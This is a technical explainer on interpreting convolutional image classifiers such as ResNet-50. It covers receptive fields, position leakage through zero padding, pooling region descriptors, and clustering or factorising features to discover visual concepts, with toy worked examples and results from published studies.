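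In both studies, the effective field of a deep layer in a trained network was about 30% to 37% as wide as the receptive field. If the same held for ResNet-50, a stage 4 position would have an effective field roughly 130 to 160 pixels wide, or four to five tiles across. This is only an extrapolation from other networks, but it shows how the influence on a position could be concentrated near its tile and still come mostly from outside it.

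### How zero padding reveals location

Padding can make two copies of the same object produce different position vectors when one is near the border, even though a convolution applies the same weights everywhere. With zero padding, a 3-wide filter applies all three weights to each interior pixel as it slides past, but only two to the first pixel. For example, if a filter has a single non-zero weight that moves its input one step to the left, a bright pixel in the first column moves off the grid and disappears, while the same pixel elsewhere stays on the grid. Later layers can use this difference as a signal of location.

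Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, show that even one convolutional layer can detect absolute position. They placed identical patches in the top left or bottom right of an image and trained a network with a single 5 × 5 filter, zero padding and global max pooling to classify the location. It did so perfectly, although the pooling supposedly discards position.

To measure how far the effect reaches from the border, they placed small ImageNet pictures in opposite corners of a black square and added an increasingly wide black margin around the square. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, could still identify the location with a margin of 128 pixels. Every pixel in a 224-pixel image is closer to a border than that, at 112 pixels or less. A network with a receptive field of just 33 pixels failed once the pictures were far from the border. Networks trained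 for the task could identify location furthest from the border, but convolutional filters trained on ImageNet and then frozen also carried location information, and did so further from the border than random filters. Ordinary training evidently leaves this information in the features, but the fact that a new classifier can read it does not prove that the original one uses it.

Another of their experiments shows that relying on position can make a network misclassify images. The task was to tell whether a red block lay to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, one class always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. A network with zero padding reached 99.8% accuracy on test images with the same arrangement, but only 8.4% when the classes swapped positions. Without padding, accuracy on the swapped images was 0.2%, because even fewer of the filter weights are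 applied to border pixels. Wider zero padding, which lets every weight be applied to every pixel, gave 89.7% on both sets.

In the table of ResNet-50's receptive fields, about 70% of stage 1 positions have a field that stays inside the image, so padding cannot affect them. From stage 3 onwards, padding can affect every position. Two patches of the same grass may therefore have different vectors because one is near a corner, and a cluster or a probe can reflect closeness to the border rather than a visual pattern. A vector from the feature map of a whole image can also contain location information that would be missing if the same region were cropped out and passed through the network by itself.

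### The field of one vector in one image

An effective receptive field averaged over many images describes a typical position, so it cannot explain why position (2, 5) in a particular photograph has its particular vector. Kim and colleagues use the term *instance-specific effective receptive field* for a map that shows how much each pixel contributed to a given feature in a given image. Any attribution method could produce this map. For convolutional networks, they use the method from *Respect the Model* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2024), which builds the map layer by layer.

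The method starts from the fact that a position vector, read before the ReLU, is a sum of contributions from positions in the layer below. If **v** is the vector and **c**ᵢ is the contribution of position *i*, then position *i*'s *sharing ratio* is

μᵢ = (**c**ᵢ · **v**) / (**v** · **v**),

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The ratio measures how far the contribution points in the direction of the final vector. Since the contributions add up to **v**, the ratios add up to one.

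Suppose **v** = (2, 1) is the sum of three contributions, (2, 0), (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, 0). Their dot products with **v** are 4, 2 and −1, and the squared length of **v** is 5, so the sharing ratios are 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2. The last is negative because that contribution has a component opposite to **v**.

The field of **v** is then the weighted sum of the fields of the lower positions, with the sharing ratios as weights. The field of a pixel is the pixel itself. Suppose the first lower position's vector comes half from pixel A and half from pixel B, the second's entirely from B, and the third's entirely from A. Pixel A's share of **v** is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2, and pixel B's is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.8. Repeating this calculation up through the layers gives every position in every layer its own map. Han and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to multiplying the ratios along each path from a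 pixel to the position and adding up the products. In effect, the method replaces the equally weighted paths of the Gaussian argument with paths weighted for one image.

Each type of layer needs its own rule for splitting the vector. A convolution multiplies each lower vector by a block of weights, and Han and colleagues divide the convolution's bias, a constant term, among the lower vectors in proportion to their lengths. In average pooling, each position contributes the same fraction of its own vector. In max pooling, only the position that supplied a channel's maximum gets credit for that channel. At a residual addition, the fields from the two branches add up, each with its own ratios.

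The contributions are taken before the ReLU, so they include contributions to channels that the ReLU then sets to zero. Han and colleagues argue that these inactive channels matter. To support this, they ran a network on an image, recorded which units the ReLUs switched off and which inputs the max-pooling steps chose, and then ran it on an empty image with those choices imposed. ResNet-50 still classified 56.9% of the ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 74.4% normally, so the recorded pattern evidently carries much of the information.

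The resulting maps are much more specific than an average field, but they depend on how the method assigns credit. Suppose (2, 1) is the sum of (3, −1) and (−1, 2). The first contribution gets a sharing ratio of 1, and the second gets 0 because it is perpendicular to the sum. Without the second contribution, the vector would be (3, −1) and the ReLU would set the grass response to zero, so a region that gets no credit can still be essential. The rule for dividing the bias is also a choice, because the network does not determine it.

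There is little direct evidence for individual fields. Han and colleagues found that vectors close to one another tended to have fields showing similar things, such as birds' heads, but they illustrated this with only a few examples. Most of their measurements are of saliency maps, which combine the fields of many positions to explain a class score, so these measurements test any one field only indirectly.

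### Positions that draw on distant pixels

Recent work on face recognition shows how far a position's evidence can lie from its tile. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) choose one position in the last feature map and change the image in small steps until that position's vector approaches zero. By default they take 500 steps, and in each the most influential pixel value changes by one brightness level out of 255. They then blur the size of the total change at each pixel to produce the map of influence.

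They first tried this on ImageNet photographs with ResNet-101. In a picture of a bear, some positions depended on a small part such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. They then compared the top row of the 7 × 7 grid in three face-recognition networks of different depths, using a photograph of a face in profile. In the shallowest network, each position depended mainly on pixels near its own tile. In the two deeper ones, the top positions depended on the centre of the face, although an upsampled heat map would have shown their values along the top edge of the picture.

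Zhang and Günther conclude that methods based on upsampling are unreliable for deep networks. Their few examples are enough to refute the assumption that a position depends only on the pixels beneath it, but they don't establish how often the displacement happens, since the published comparison shows one face and a handful of positions. Their method is also biased. It finds pixels that can drive the vector to zero, which need not be the pixels that produced it, and it scales each map to its own maximum, which can make a weak influence look strong.

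Face-recognition networks may also be an extreme case. They typically flatten the last feature map instead of averaging it, so each position has its own weights in the next layer. Face images are cropped and aligned so that the eyes and nose fall in roughly the same place. A position at the top, where there is little to see, can then learn to use information from the centre of the face. ResNet-50 averages its positions and receives objects in varied places, so training is less likely to assign each position a special role. This explanation is a conjecture, but it is a reason not to assume that ordinary classifiers show as much displacement.

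### When upsampling is still defensible

Upsampling is a fair approximation at stages 1 and 2 of ResNet-50, because the receptive fields are 35 and 91 pixels wide, the offset is a few pixels at most, and influence is concentrated near the centre of each field. A heat map of an early channel that responds to stripes will show roughly where the stripes are.

At stage 4, a position can still support a rough statement about a large object, such as that a channel responds on the left side of the picture, where the dog is. Han and colleagues' results give some support for this. They tested explanation methods on 752 ImageNet images with outlined objects. For ResNet-50, the highest point of maps from Grad-CAM, a method that upsamples a 7 × 7 grid of class evidence, fell on the object in 94.6% of cases, compared with 95.3% for the best full-resolution method. The test is lenient because photographers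 tend to put their subject in the middle of the frame, where a large object is hard to miss.

An upsampled stage 4 map is not good enough to determine whether the network responded to a bird's beak or to the branch next to it, trace an object's outline, or interpret a response at the edge of the image. The smooth contours of a heat map are especially misleading here because interpolation creates all the detail finer than 32 pixels. Drawing the 49 cells as plain blocks, with the offset corrected, shows the resolution more accurately.

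If a conclusion depends on the location, the analyst should test that location on the image in question. A simple check is to blur everything outside the supposed region, run the network again and compare the new position vector with the old one. If the vector changes substantially, it depended partly on pixels outside the region. Blurring can itself disturb the network, so it helps to repeat the check with a different fill, such as the average colour, and compare the result with an instance-specific field. Agreement between the result and the field is much better evidence than a heat map that happens to cover the right object.

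## How are positions combined into a description of a region or an image?

A region such as a wheel usually covers several positions of a feature map, and the whole image covers all of them. To describe either with a single vector, an analyst has to decide which positions to include and how to combine them.

### Averages, maxima and flattening

Let **v**ᵢ be the position vector at position *i*. The smallest descriptor is a single **v**ᵢ, such as (2, 1) at the top right of the toy map. For a larger region, the analyst gives each position a weight *m*ᵢ, from 0 for a position outside the region to 1 for a position fully inside it. The *average over the mask* is

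Σᵢ *m*ᵢ**v**ᵢ / Σᵢ *m*ᵢ.

Weights of 1 for the top two positions and 0 for the others give a weighted average of (3, 0.5). If the region covers half of the first position and a quarter of the second, the weights are 0.5 and 0.25, and the average is (2.5, 0.25) / 0.75, or about (3.33, 0.33). Setting every weight to 1 is called *global average pooling* and gives (1.5, 1).

The *maximum over a region* keeps each channel's largest value in that region. It is (4, 2) over the whole toy map and (4, 1) over the top row. *Flattening* keeps every value. At stage 4 of ResNet-50, the flattened vector is 49 times as long as a pooled one, which makes a large difference when training a probe.

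The maximum vector (4, 2) occurs at no position in the toy map. Its 4 comes from the ball at the top left and its 2 from the grass at the bottom right, so it describes a patch that is both strongly round and strongly grassy, though the map contains no such patch. The average vector (1.5, 1) doesn't occur at any position either, but its score can be traced back to the positions. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) point out in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* that applying a linear classifier to the average vector gives the same scores as applying it at each position and averaging the results. With the earlier weights for "ball", 2 and −1, the four positions score 8, 3, −1 and −2, and their average is 2, the image's logit. The maximum vector would score 6, which differs from that average.

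Choosing between the average and the maximum often makes little difference to recognition accuracy. *Deep Attributes from Context-Aware Regional Neural Codes* (2015) describes a method that combines features from many candidate regions into one description of an image. Averaging scored 87.3% and the maximum 86.1% when the method pooled all the regions together; the scores were 89.3% and 89.7% when it first grouped the regions by size.

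The choice between averaging and taking the maximum matters more for interpretation. Averaging over 49 positions gives each one a weight of about 2%, so a small object is diluted. Taking the maximum preserves the object's strongest responses, but it doesn't show how much of the region produced them or whether they occurred together.

### Pooling inside a box

Object detectors need to reduce boxes of any size to a fixed number of values while keeping some of the layout. *Fast R-CNN* (2015) introduced *region of interest (RoI) pooling* to do this. It divides a box of *h* × *w* positions into a grid of *H* × *W* bins, each covering roughly *h*/*H* × *w*/*W* positions, and takes the maximum of every channel in every bin. With one row and two columns of bins, the toy map becomes (4, 1) for the left half and (2, 2) for the right. Unlike the global maximum, this result still shows that the ball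 is on the left.

A box drawn in pixels rarely lines up with the grid, so RoI pooling rounds the box's edges to whole positions. At stage 4 of ResNet-50, a left edge at pixel 78 has the grid coordinate 78/32 ≈ 2.44. Rounding it to 2 moves the edge to pixel 64, an error of 14 pixels out of a possible 16.

*RoIAlign*, which He, Gkioxari and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Mask R-CNN*, keeps the fractional coordinates. It computes a vector at each of four regularly spaced points in each bin, then takes the average or maximum of the four. Each vector comes from bilinear interpolation, which averages the vectors at the nearest positions and gives closer ones more weight. In the toy map, positions are four pixels apart, so a point in the top row at pixel column 1 lies at column 0.25 of the map. Interpolation gives 0.75 × (4, 0) + 0.25 × (2, 1) = (3.5, 0.25), while rounding would give (4, 0).

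Kaiming He and colleagues found that replacing RoI pooling with RoIAlign in a ResNet-50 detector that outlines objects raised its average precision from 26.9 to 30.3 with positions 16 pixels apart, and from 23.6 to 30.9 with positions 32 pixels apart. A third method, which interpolates but still rounds the box, reached only about 27, so the gain came from avoiding the rounding. Taking the maximum instead of the average inside RoIAlign changed the score by 0.1. They expected rounding to do less harm to classification, which tolerates small shifts. But rounding does matter when an analyst compares a beak with the branch beside it, because a shift of half a position can change which of the two the vector mostly describes.

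### Where the boundaries come from

The simplest regions are single positions on the feature map's grid, or square blocks of them. The concept-discovery method CRAFT uses similar regions, square image patches. Such regions require no further model, but Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues object in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* that they look like blocks and may not match the boundaries of any object or meaningful part.

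*Superpixels* follow visible edges more closely. Algorithms such as SLIC form them by grouping neighbouring pixels of similar colour, and the ACE method takes its candidate concepts from such superpixels. A segmentation model can find whole objects and their parts. Grobrügge and colleagues use the Segment Anything Model (SAM) and keep every mask that covers at least 1% of the image. In a 224 × 224 image, that is about 502 pixels, or about half the area of one stage 4 tile.

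People can also draw the outlines of objects. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, use the resulting masks to learn one weight per channel for each image, so that the weighted sum of the channels, enlarged to the image's size, reproduces the mask as closely as possible. The weights serve as the descriptor and capture what separates the object from its background in that image, so the same car could get a different descriptor in front of a different background.

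Superpixel algorithms, segmentation models and people all draw boundaries without reference to the classifier, so the results may not match the way the classifier divides the scene. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) therefore takes the boundaries from the activations. It first clusters the position vectors of the highest chosen layer. It then uses each resulting segment as a mask for the layer below, clusters only the positions inside that mask, and repeats the process down the network. *Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) clusters vectors that combine features from several layers, as ECLAD does, and treats each cluster's positions as a region.

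Boundaries from activations can match objects fairly well. Boubekki and colleagues used the last block of a vision transformer to divide each photograph into five clusters, then looked for a segment that matched a labelled object's box. A segment matched if the area it shared with the box was more than half of their combined area. They found a match in 62.7% of cases on the VOC 2007 photographs, compared with 43.1% for SLIC. Using the true box to pick the best segment inflates both figures, and the result may not hold for convolutional networks.

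The right source of region boundaries depends on the question. Boundaries computed from the activations show which parts of the image the network treats alike. They are poorly suited to testing whether the network distinguishes a wheel from the car body, because if it doesn't, no boundary will appear between them. That test requires masks drawn by people or produced by a separate segmentation model.

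### From a pixel mask to a 7 × 7 grid

A mask drawn on the photograph must first go through the same resizing and cropping as the photograph. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports that 98 of its 368 masks lay partly outside the model's crop, with an average of 5.1% of the mask area missing. Before a correction, its evaluation gave a chance-level score of 0.5 to any target wholly outside the crop, although such targets cannot be meaningfully scored.

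The analyst then has to turn the 224 × 224 mask into 49 weights. One rule, from *R-CNN minus R* (2015), maps each position back to a point in the image and includes the position if that point lies inside the region. Another sets each weight to the fraction of the position's 32 × 32 pixel tile that the mask covers. The half-cell offset from the previous section also applies, so in the PyTorch version of ResNet-50 the tiles should be centred on pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on.

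A third way to choose the weights is to enlarge the feature map to the size of the photograph and average over the mask's pixels. Interpolation makes the vector at pixel *p* a weighted sum Σᵢ α*ₚ*ᵢ**v**ᵢ of nearby position vectors. Averaging over the mask's pixels therefore gives Σᵢ *w*ᵢ**v**ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is the average of α*ₚ*ᵢ over those pixels. The result is still a weighted sum of the original 49 vectors, although the method may look more precise.

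The rules differ most for objects smaller than a cell. Take a bird's head 24 pixels wide and 24 high:

| Rule | Head inside one tile | Head centred where four tiles meet |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction covered | one weight of 0.56 | four weights of 0.14 |
| Include if at least half covered | one position | no positions |
| Include if the tile's centre is covered | one position | no positions |

A shift of a few pixels can thus remove the head from the analysis. Under the centre rule, a randomly placed square of this size contains a centre with probability (24/32)² ≈ 56%, so it is left out 44% of the time. Fractional weights always include it, but dividing the four weights of 0.14 by their sum makes each 0.25, so the descriptor is a plain average of four vectors whose tiles are mostly background.

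Stage 2 is better for finding such an object because its positions are 8 pixels apart, so the head covers about nine of them. If the analysis needs stage 4, it is worth recording each mask's area in cells and separately reporting results for masks smaller than one cell.

### Joining several layers

Early layers locate patterns precisely, while late layers respond more to what an object is. *Hypercolumns for Object Segmentation and Fine-grained Localization* (Hariharan, Arbeláez and colleagues, 2014) combines both kinds of information in a *hypercolumn*, a list of the activations above a pixel in several layers. The method enlarges each layer's feature map to a common size by bilinear interpolation and joins the vectors at each location. In one example, layers with 256, 384 and 4,096 channels give a vector of 4,736 numbers. Joining stages 2 to 4 of ResNet-50 would give 512 + 1,024 + 2,048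 = 3,584 numbers.

The finer layers helped most when outlines had to be accurate. Hariharan and colleagues scored predicted object outlines by their overlap with the true ones. With an AlexNet-style network, hypercolumns raised mean precision from 44.0 to 49.1 when an overlap of 0.5 was enough, and from 16.3 to 29.1 when 0.7 was required.

A classifier trained on layers that were joined without rescaling can learn small weights for channels with large values. Clustering and nearest-neighbour searches have no such weights. The squared distance between two joined vectors is the sum of the squared distances in each layer, so a layer with large values can determine the result on its own.

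In the toy layer, the ball, (4, 0), is closer to the mixed position, (2, 1), than to the first patch of grass, (0, 1), with distances of 2.24 and 4.12. Suppose an early layer has one channel, with values of 100 at the ball, 130 at the mixed position and 101 at the grass. Appending this channel to the vectors changes the distances to 30.1 and 4.2, so the grass is now closer. Dividing the early channel by 100 first gives distances of 2.26 and 4.12, which restores the original order.

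Differences of this size occur in practice. Liu, Rabinovich and Berg (2015), in *ParseNet*, plotted activations from four layers of a network and found that some were about a hundred times larger than others. They then trained networks to label every pixel of a scene from joined layers and scored them by mean overlap with the true labels. Without rescaling, the score was 39.5 with three layers, 36.5 with four and practically zero with five. The five-layer score rose to 40.4 when they divided each layer's vector by its length and learned a new scale for each channel before joining the layers. The five-layer network failed without rescaling even though training could adjust its weights, so differences in scale are a greater concern for methods that cannot adjust weights.

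Even after rescaling, layers may not contribute equally to a distance. Boubekki and colleagues divide each layer's activations by their length and then by the number of channels plus one, and Boubekki and Clemmensen use nearly the same rule. The first division already gives the activations length one, however many channels the layer has. The second makes the activations of stage 4 of ResNet-50, which has 2,048 channels, about a quarter as long as those of stage 2, which has 512, so stage 2 can contribute about 16 times as much to a squared distance.

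This may help explain a result from Boubekki and Clemmensen, who classified images by assigning positions to clusters learned for each class. On a benchmark of 200 bird species, test accuracy was 75.2% with clusters from the last block of a ResNet-34 and 52.8% with clusters from the last three blocks. They attribute the drop to shallower features making the class signal less distinct. The scaling would amplify that effect, although they did not test other scales. A simple safeguard is to measure how much each layer contributes to the distances between random pairs of positions and report those shares with the clusters.

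### Reading a region in context or cutting it out

All the descriptors so far come from one pass over the whole image. *Particular object retrieval with integral max-pooling of CNN activations* (2015) notes that, because receptive fields are large, a vector pooled over a rectangle of the feature map captures a larger area of the image than the rectangle itself. A mask on the feature map selects positions, but it cannot remove the information those positions already contain from outside the mask.

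The alternative is to cut the region out, resize it to 224 × 224 and run the network again. Kowal and colleagues do this to remove context. They set every pixel outside the segment to zero, enlarge the segment, and average the new feature map over all its positions.

The drawback of enlarging a segment is that the network receives an unusual input. A wheel 64 pixels wide covers about four positions of stage 4 in the original photograph, but after enlargement it fills all 49, at 3.5 times its original width. Grobrügge and colleagues similarly criticise ACE for cropping its segments, padding them with an average colour and resizing them, which distorts their proportions, discards their scale and adds noise. Boubekki and colleagues also object to Kowal and colleagues' procedure because masked images probably produce activations unlike those from ordinary photographs.

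The colour used to mask part of an image can itself affect a classifier's accuracy. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) removed more and more segments from images and measured ResNet-50's accuracy. The average area under the accuracy curve was 0.388 when black replaced the segments and 0.440 when grey did, even though the same parts of the image were missing. The paper's own method, *layer masking*, did better than either. It passes the mask through the network along with the image, so that each layer can exclude the removed area instead of processing a coloured patch.

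Layer masking is a compromise between the two readings, but it fills the border of the region with averages of neighbouring values. Grobrügge and colleagues point out that this can erase the shape of a tightly outlined tyre. They leave the first convolution unmasked, which lets in a narrow band of surroundings. Before applying a mask that covers more than a quarter of the image, they shrink it so that a background region does not reveal the outline of the object in front of it.

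Few studies directly compare in-context and cut-out features. *DenseNet* (2014), a paper on computing features for many regions at once, shows both kinds for a few images and reports that they look similar. Detection results are more systematic. *Object Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that taking region features from a shared feature map gave about the same accuracy as encoding each crop separately and made detection up to 146 times faster. But each detector was trained on its own kind of feature, so equal accuracy does not show that the features themselves are similar.

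The two also seem to carry different information. Hariharan and colleagues raised their precision from 56.5 to 60.0 by adding features from regions with the background masked out to features from the full box. They had trained a network on masked regions, so these inputs resembled its training data, but they also enlarged the set of candidates, which may account for part of the gain. In vision transformers, training a region's in-context features to resemble the features of its crop improves region classification (*DeCLIP*, 2025), so the original features must have differed from the crop's in ways that affected classification.

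None of these results includes the distance between a region's crop vector and its in-context vector in an unmodified ResNet-50. An analyst can compare the two by encoding a few hundred regions both ways and checking how often a crop's nearest in-context vector comes from the same region. If the rate is low, clusters or probes built on crops may not describe how the network processes a whole photograph. In-context features are better for explaining a prediction because the network computed them while making it. Crops are useful for studying how the network would respond to the region alone.

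### What each descriptor keeps and loses

| Descriptor | Toy result | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single position vector | (2, 1) at the top right | Which channels respond together in one place | The rest of the region |
| Average over a mask | (3, 0.5) for the top row | The typical response in the region | Layout, and the strength of small patterns |
| Maximum over a region | (4, 2) for the whole map | The strongest response of each channel | Extent, and whether responses occurred together |
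| RoI pooling, two bins | (4, 1) and (2, 2) | Coarse layout inside a box | Exact edges, because of rounding |
| RoIAlign | (3.5, 0.25) at one sampled point | Coarse layout, with more accurate edges | Detail finer than the grid |
| Global average | (1.5, 1) | Everything ResNet-50's final layer uses | All layout |
| Flattened map | (4, 0, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0, 2) | Every value and its position | Easy matching of objects that have moved |
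| Joined layers | Depends on the scaling | Fine location and object-level patterns | The layers' original relative scale, if rescaled |
| Re-encoded crop | Needs a second pass | The response to the region alone | Context, original size and an ordinary input |

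## What do clusters of these features show?

Analysts cluster vectors to find images or regions that a layer represents similarly. An algorithm groups similar vectors, and the analyst then looks at the images or patches they came from. A cluster is evidence that its members are similar under the chosen distance measure. Analysts need separate tests to establish whether the members share a pattern people can name and whether the classifier relies on it.

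### From clusters of images to clusters of regions

Bäuerle and colleagues cluster whole images. They pool each channel over the grid and divide it by its largest absolute value in the dataset, so that channels with large values don't dominate the distances. They group images with similar vectors and call each group a neural activation pattern. For ImageNet networks, they usually used average pooling and 1% of the training set, or about 12,000 images. Their clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense groups of at least five images and can leave isolated images out. They ruled out *k*-means because it requires setting the number of clusters in advance, and the number of concepts in a layer is unknown.

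The type of pooling affected which images were clustered together. In an early layer of the Inception V3 network, maximum pooling put images with artificial white backgrounds in the same cluster as images that merely had bright areas. Average pooling divided the white-background images among three clusters. Adding each channel's standard deviation put most of them in one cluster, because the standard deviation distinguishes a weak response everywhere from a strong response in a few places.

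In a late layer of ResNet-50 V2, one cluster consisted of photographs of people holding fish. Some clusters in the prediction layer also contained only people holding fish, and almost all of ImageNet's training photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, show a person with the catch. The cluster is a good reason to suspect that the network relies on the people, but it can't confirm this, because each photograph has only one vector and the fish and the person appear together in every photograph in the cluster.

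When regions are clustered, a hand, a fish and the water in the same photograph have separate vectors, so a cluster can collect the same part or background from many photographs, and each photograph can contribute to several clusters. For example, Grobrügge and colleagues clustered regions from ImageNet's "tailed frog" class and found that one cluster consisted of human hands. An analyst can look up which photographs contain the hands and where.

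### How k-means groups regions

According to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), most methods for finding concepts in a layer use either clustering, often *k*-means, or matrix factorisation. The *k*-means algorithm divides the vectors into *k* groups:

1. Choose *k* starting centres, often at random from the data.
2. Assign every vector to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of its vectors.
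4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no vector changes group.

Each round reduces the total squared distance between the vectors and their centres, or leaves it unchanged. The algorithm can still stop before it reaches the lowest possible total, as the toy map shows. Its four position vectors are (4, 0) for the ball, (2, 1) for the mixed position, and (0, 1) and (0, 2) for grass. If *k* is 2 and the starting centres are (4, 0) and (0, 1), the mixed vector is grouped with the grass vectors, because it is 2 away from (0, 1) and 2.24 away from (4, 0). The grass centre moves to (0.67, 1.33), no vector changes group, and the algorithm stops with a total of 3.33. If it starts from (2, 1) and (0, 1) instead, the ball and mixed vectors form one group and the two grass vectors form the other, with a total of 3.00. The usual remedy is to run the algorithm from many sets of starting centres and keep the result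 with the lowest total.

To group vectors by cosine similarity, the analyst first divides each one by its length. Ordinary distance and cosine similarity then agree on which vectors are closest, because the squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. In the toy example, with starting centres (4, 0) and (0, 1), the mixed vector now joins the cluster of the ball, its nearest neighbour by cosine similarity.

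### How matrix factorisation lets a region belong to several patterns

The mixed position contains both a ball and grass, but *k*-means has to put it in one group. *Non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF) avoids this by writing the data as

*A* ≈ *UV*.

*A* has a row for each region and a column for each channel. Each of the *r* rows of *V* is a pattern of channel values, and each row of *U* gives the amount of each pattern in one region. The algorithm searches for the *U* and *V*, with no negative entries, that minimise the squared difference between *A* and *UV*. It typically alternates between improving *U* with *V* fixed and improving *V* with *U* fixed until the error stops falling.

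With *r* = 2, the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce the toy map exactly. The mixed position's row in *U* is (2, 1), meaning two units of the round pattern and one of the grass pattern. *k*-means is a restricted factorisation in which each row of *U* contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so it describes each region only by the centre of its cluster.

NMF requires activations that are zero or positive, such as those after a ReLU. The patterns it finds then cannot cancel each other out, which makes a region easier to read as a combination of parts.

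A perfect fit doesn't guarantee that the patterns are the right ones. Suppose every ball in a dataset touches grass, so the only vectors are (2, 1) and (1, 2). The patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce them exactly, but so do (2, 1) and (1, 2). We therefore can't tell from the factorisation whether the layer has separate patterns for balls and grass or two patterns that each mix them. Adding photographs of balls on bare floors would rule out the mixed patterns, because they can't reproduce a vector such as (4, 0), while the separate patterns can.

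### Grouping channels instead of regions

Both methods above group the rows of *A*. *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, 2023) introduces MAGE, which groups the columns, or channels. MAGE cuts each image into square patches and runs each patch through the network. For every channel, it records the coordinates of the patches that produce the strongest responses, then joins these coordinates across all the images into one vector. In a test with 512 photographs of cats and dogs and five patches per photograph, each channel's vector had 5,120 coordinates. MAGE then uses *k*-means to group channels with similar vectors, which are the channels that respond in the same places.

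A group might contain all the channels that respond around a dog's muzzle. Such groups are useful for dividing a layer into working parts, which the analyst can switch off one at a time. But each channel can belong to only one group, which doesn't suit a polysemantic channel that responds to both dog faces and arrays of dots. Channels for different patterns can also be grouped together because the patterns usually appear side by side, as eyes and noses do.

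### How the main methods developed

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, the starting point for most later work on region clusters. ACE takes about 50 images of one class and uses SLIC to divide each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 superpixels, to capture objects, parts and textures. It enlarges each superpixel to the network's input size, records its activations in a late layer of Inception V3, and clusters these activations by *k*-means with Euclidean distance. It then discards superpixels that lie far from their cluster's centre. In photographs of police vans, for example, a patch of grass that appears in only one image should be discarded, while asphalt, which appears in almost all of them, should form a cluster. A separate score ranks the clusters by their importance to the class.

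Thirty people took part in the tests of ACE. In one test, they looked at six images and identified the one that didn't belong 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% of the time for concepts labelled by people. In another, they chose between four segments from one cluster and four random segments from the same class, and picked the cluster 95.6% of the time. When they described the cluster in one word, an average of 56% used the most common word or a synonym. These results show that the segments in a cluster look alike to people. However, ACE had already removed the segments that fitted worst, and none of these tasks involved the network's behaviour.

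*Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (2022) criticizes ACE because the network plays no part in drawing its superpixels and because ACE relies on several rules of thumb to discard segments and clusters. ICE, published in 2021, replaces superpixels with positions on the feature map. According to Grobrügge and colleagues, ICE applies NMF to the feature maps to find directions that appear often, and its developers used 10 patterns. They tested whether people could match a highlighted region to the right pattern.

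Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, criticise ICE for treating grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. ICE applies NMF to the vector at each position without including the coordinates, so it can separate the two patches of grass only if their vectors differ. They may well differ, because of zero padding or because the patches have different surroundings.

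CRAFT combines elements of ACE and ICE. It takes the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it misclassifies. It enlarges square crops of these images, averages each crop's feature map over all positions and applies NMF to the averages. For the class "chain saw", CRAFT found patterns in a ResNet-50 V2 that appeared to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

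If a pattern is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and applies NMF to their activations at an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues argue that this works because late layers merge the different patterns of a class to reach a single prediction, while earlier layers keep them separate. In their experiments, people found the resulting sub-patterns more coherent than the original pattern.

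Fel and colleagues also tested whether CRAFT helps people predict a network's behaviour. Participants studied a small set of images with the network's predictions and explanations, then predicted its output for new images. CRAFT significantly improved their predictions in two of the three scenarios. This test provides better evidence than an odd-one-out test because it concerns the network as well as the pictures. But participants could still succeed by learning a cue that only correlates with the one the network uses.

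The later methods ECLAD and NAVE use whole photographs, which avoids the unusual inputs that enlarged segments create. They also join the activations of several layers at each location, which gives finer maps than the last layer alone. Both group the joined vectors by *k*-means, but NAVE can also use hierarchical clustering, which starts with each vector in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. Boubekki and colleagues, who developed NAVE, applied the hierarchical version to a ResNet-18's activations on 800 bird photographs. Several clusters covered plain backgrounds. Another collected heads, eyes, tails and long feathers from different birds, which suggests that the network treats these as signs of a bird even though they look different.

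All these methods represent a concept by a single vector, either a centre or a direction. Vielhaben and colleagues' *multi-dimensional concept discovery* (MCD, 2023) lets a concept occupy several dimensions, so that the vectors for wheels seen from the front and from the side, for example, can belong to the same concept even if they point in different directions. MCD takes position vectors from whole images and groups them by *sparse subspace clustering*, which writes each vector as a combination of a few others and groups vectors that can be built from one another. It then applies principal component analysis to each group, and the few directions in which the group's vectors vary most define the concept.

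### Whether people can tell the clusters apart

Grobrügge and colleagues compared ACE and MCD with their own method, HU-MCD, which replaces MCD's grid positions with outlines from the segmentation model SAM. They showed 41 people an image with one region highlighted, along with five clusters from the same class, and asked which cluster the region belonged to. Participants could choose up to three clusters or none. They also marked the clusters they recognised and described each of those in one or two words.

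| | Correct matches | Clusters recognised | Recognised, with a unique description |
|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 61.0% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 37.8% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 38.4% |

ACE's 43% is far below its 99% in the odd-one-out test, probably because this task is much harder. People can easily spot a picture of a wheel among pictures of fur, but it is harder to decide which of five clusters from the same class a patch of fur came from. MCD's clusters were recognisable about as often as ACE's, but people matched fewer of them correctly. Grobrügge and colleagues found that MCD's clusters for a class were very similar to one another, so people could recognise each one but not tell them apart.

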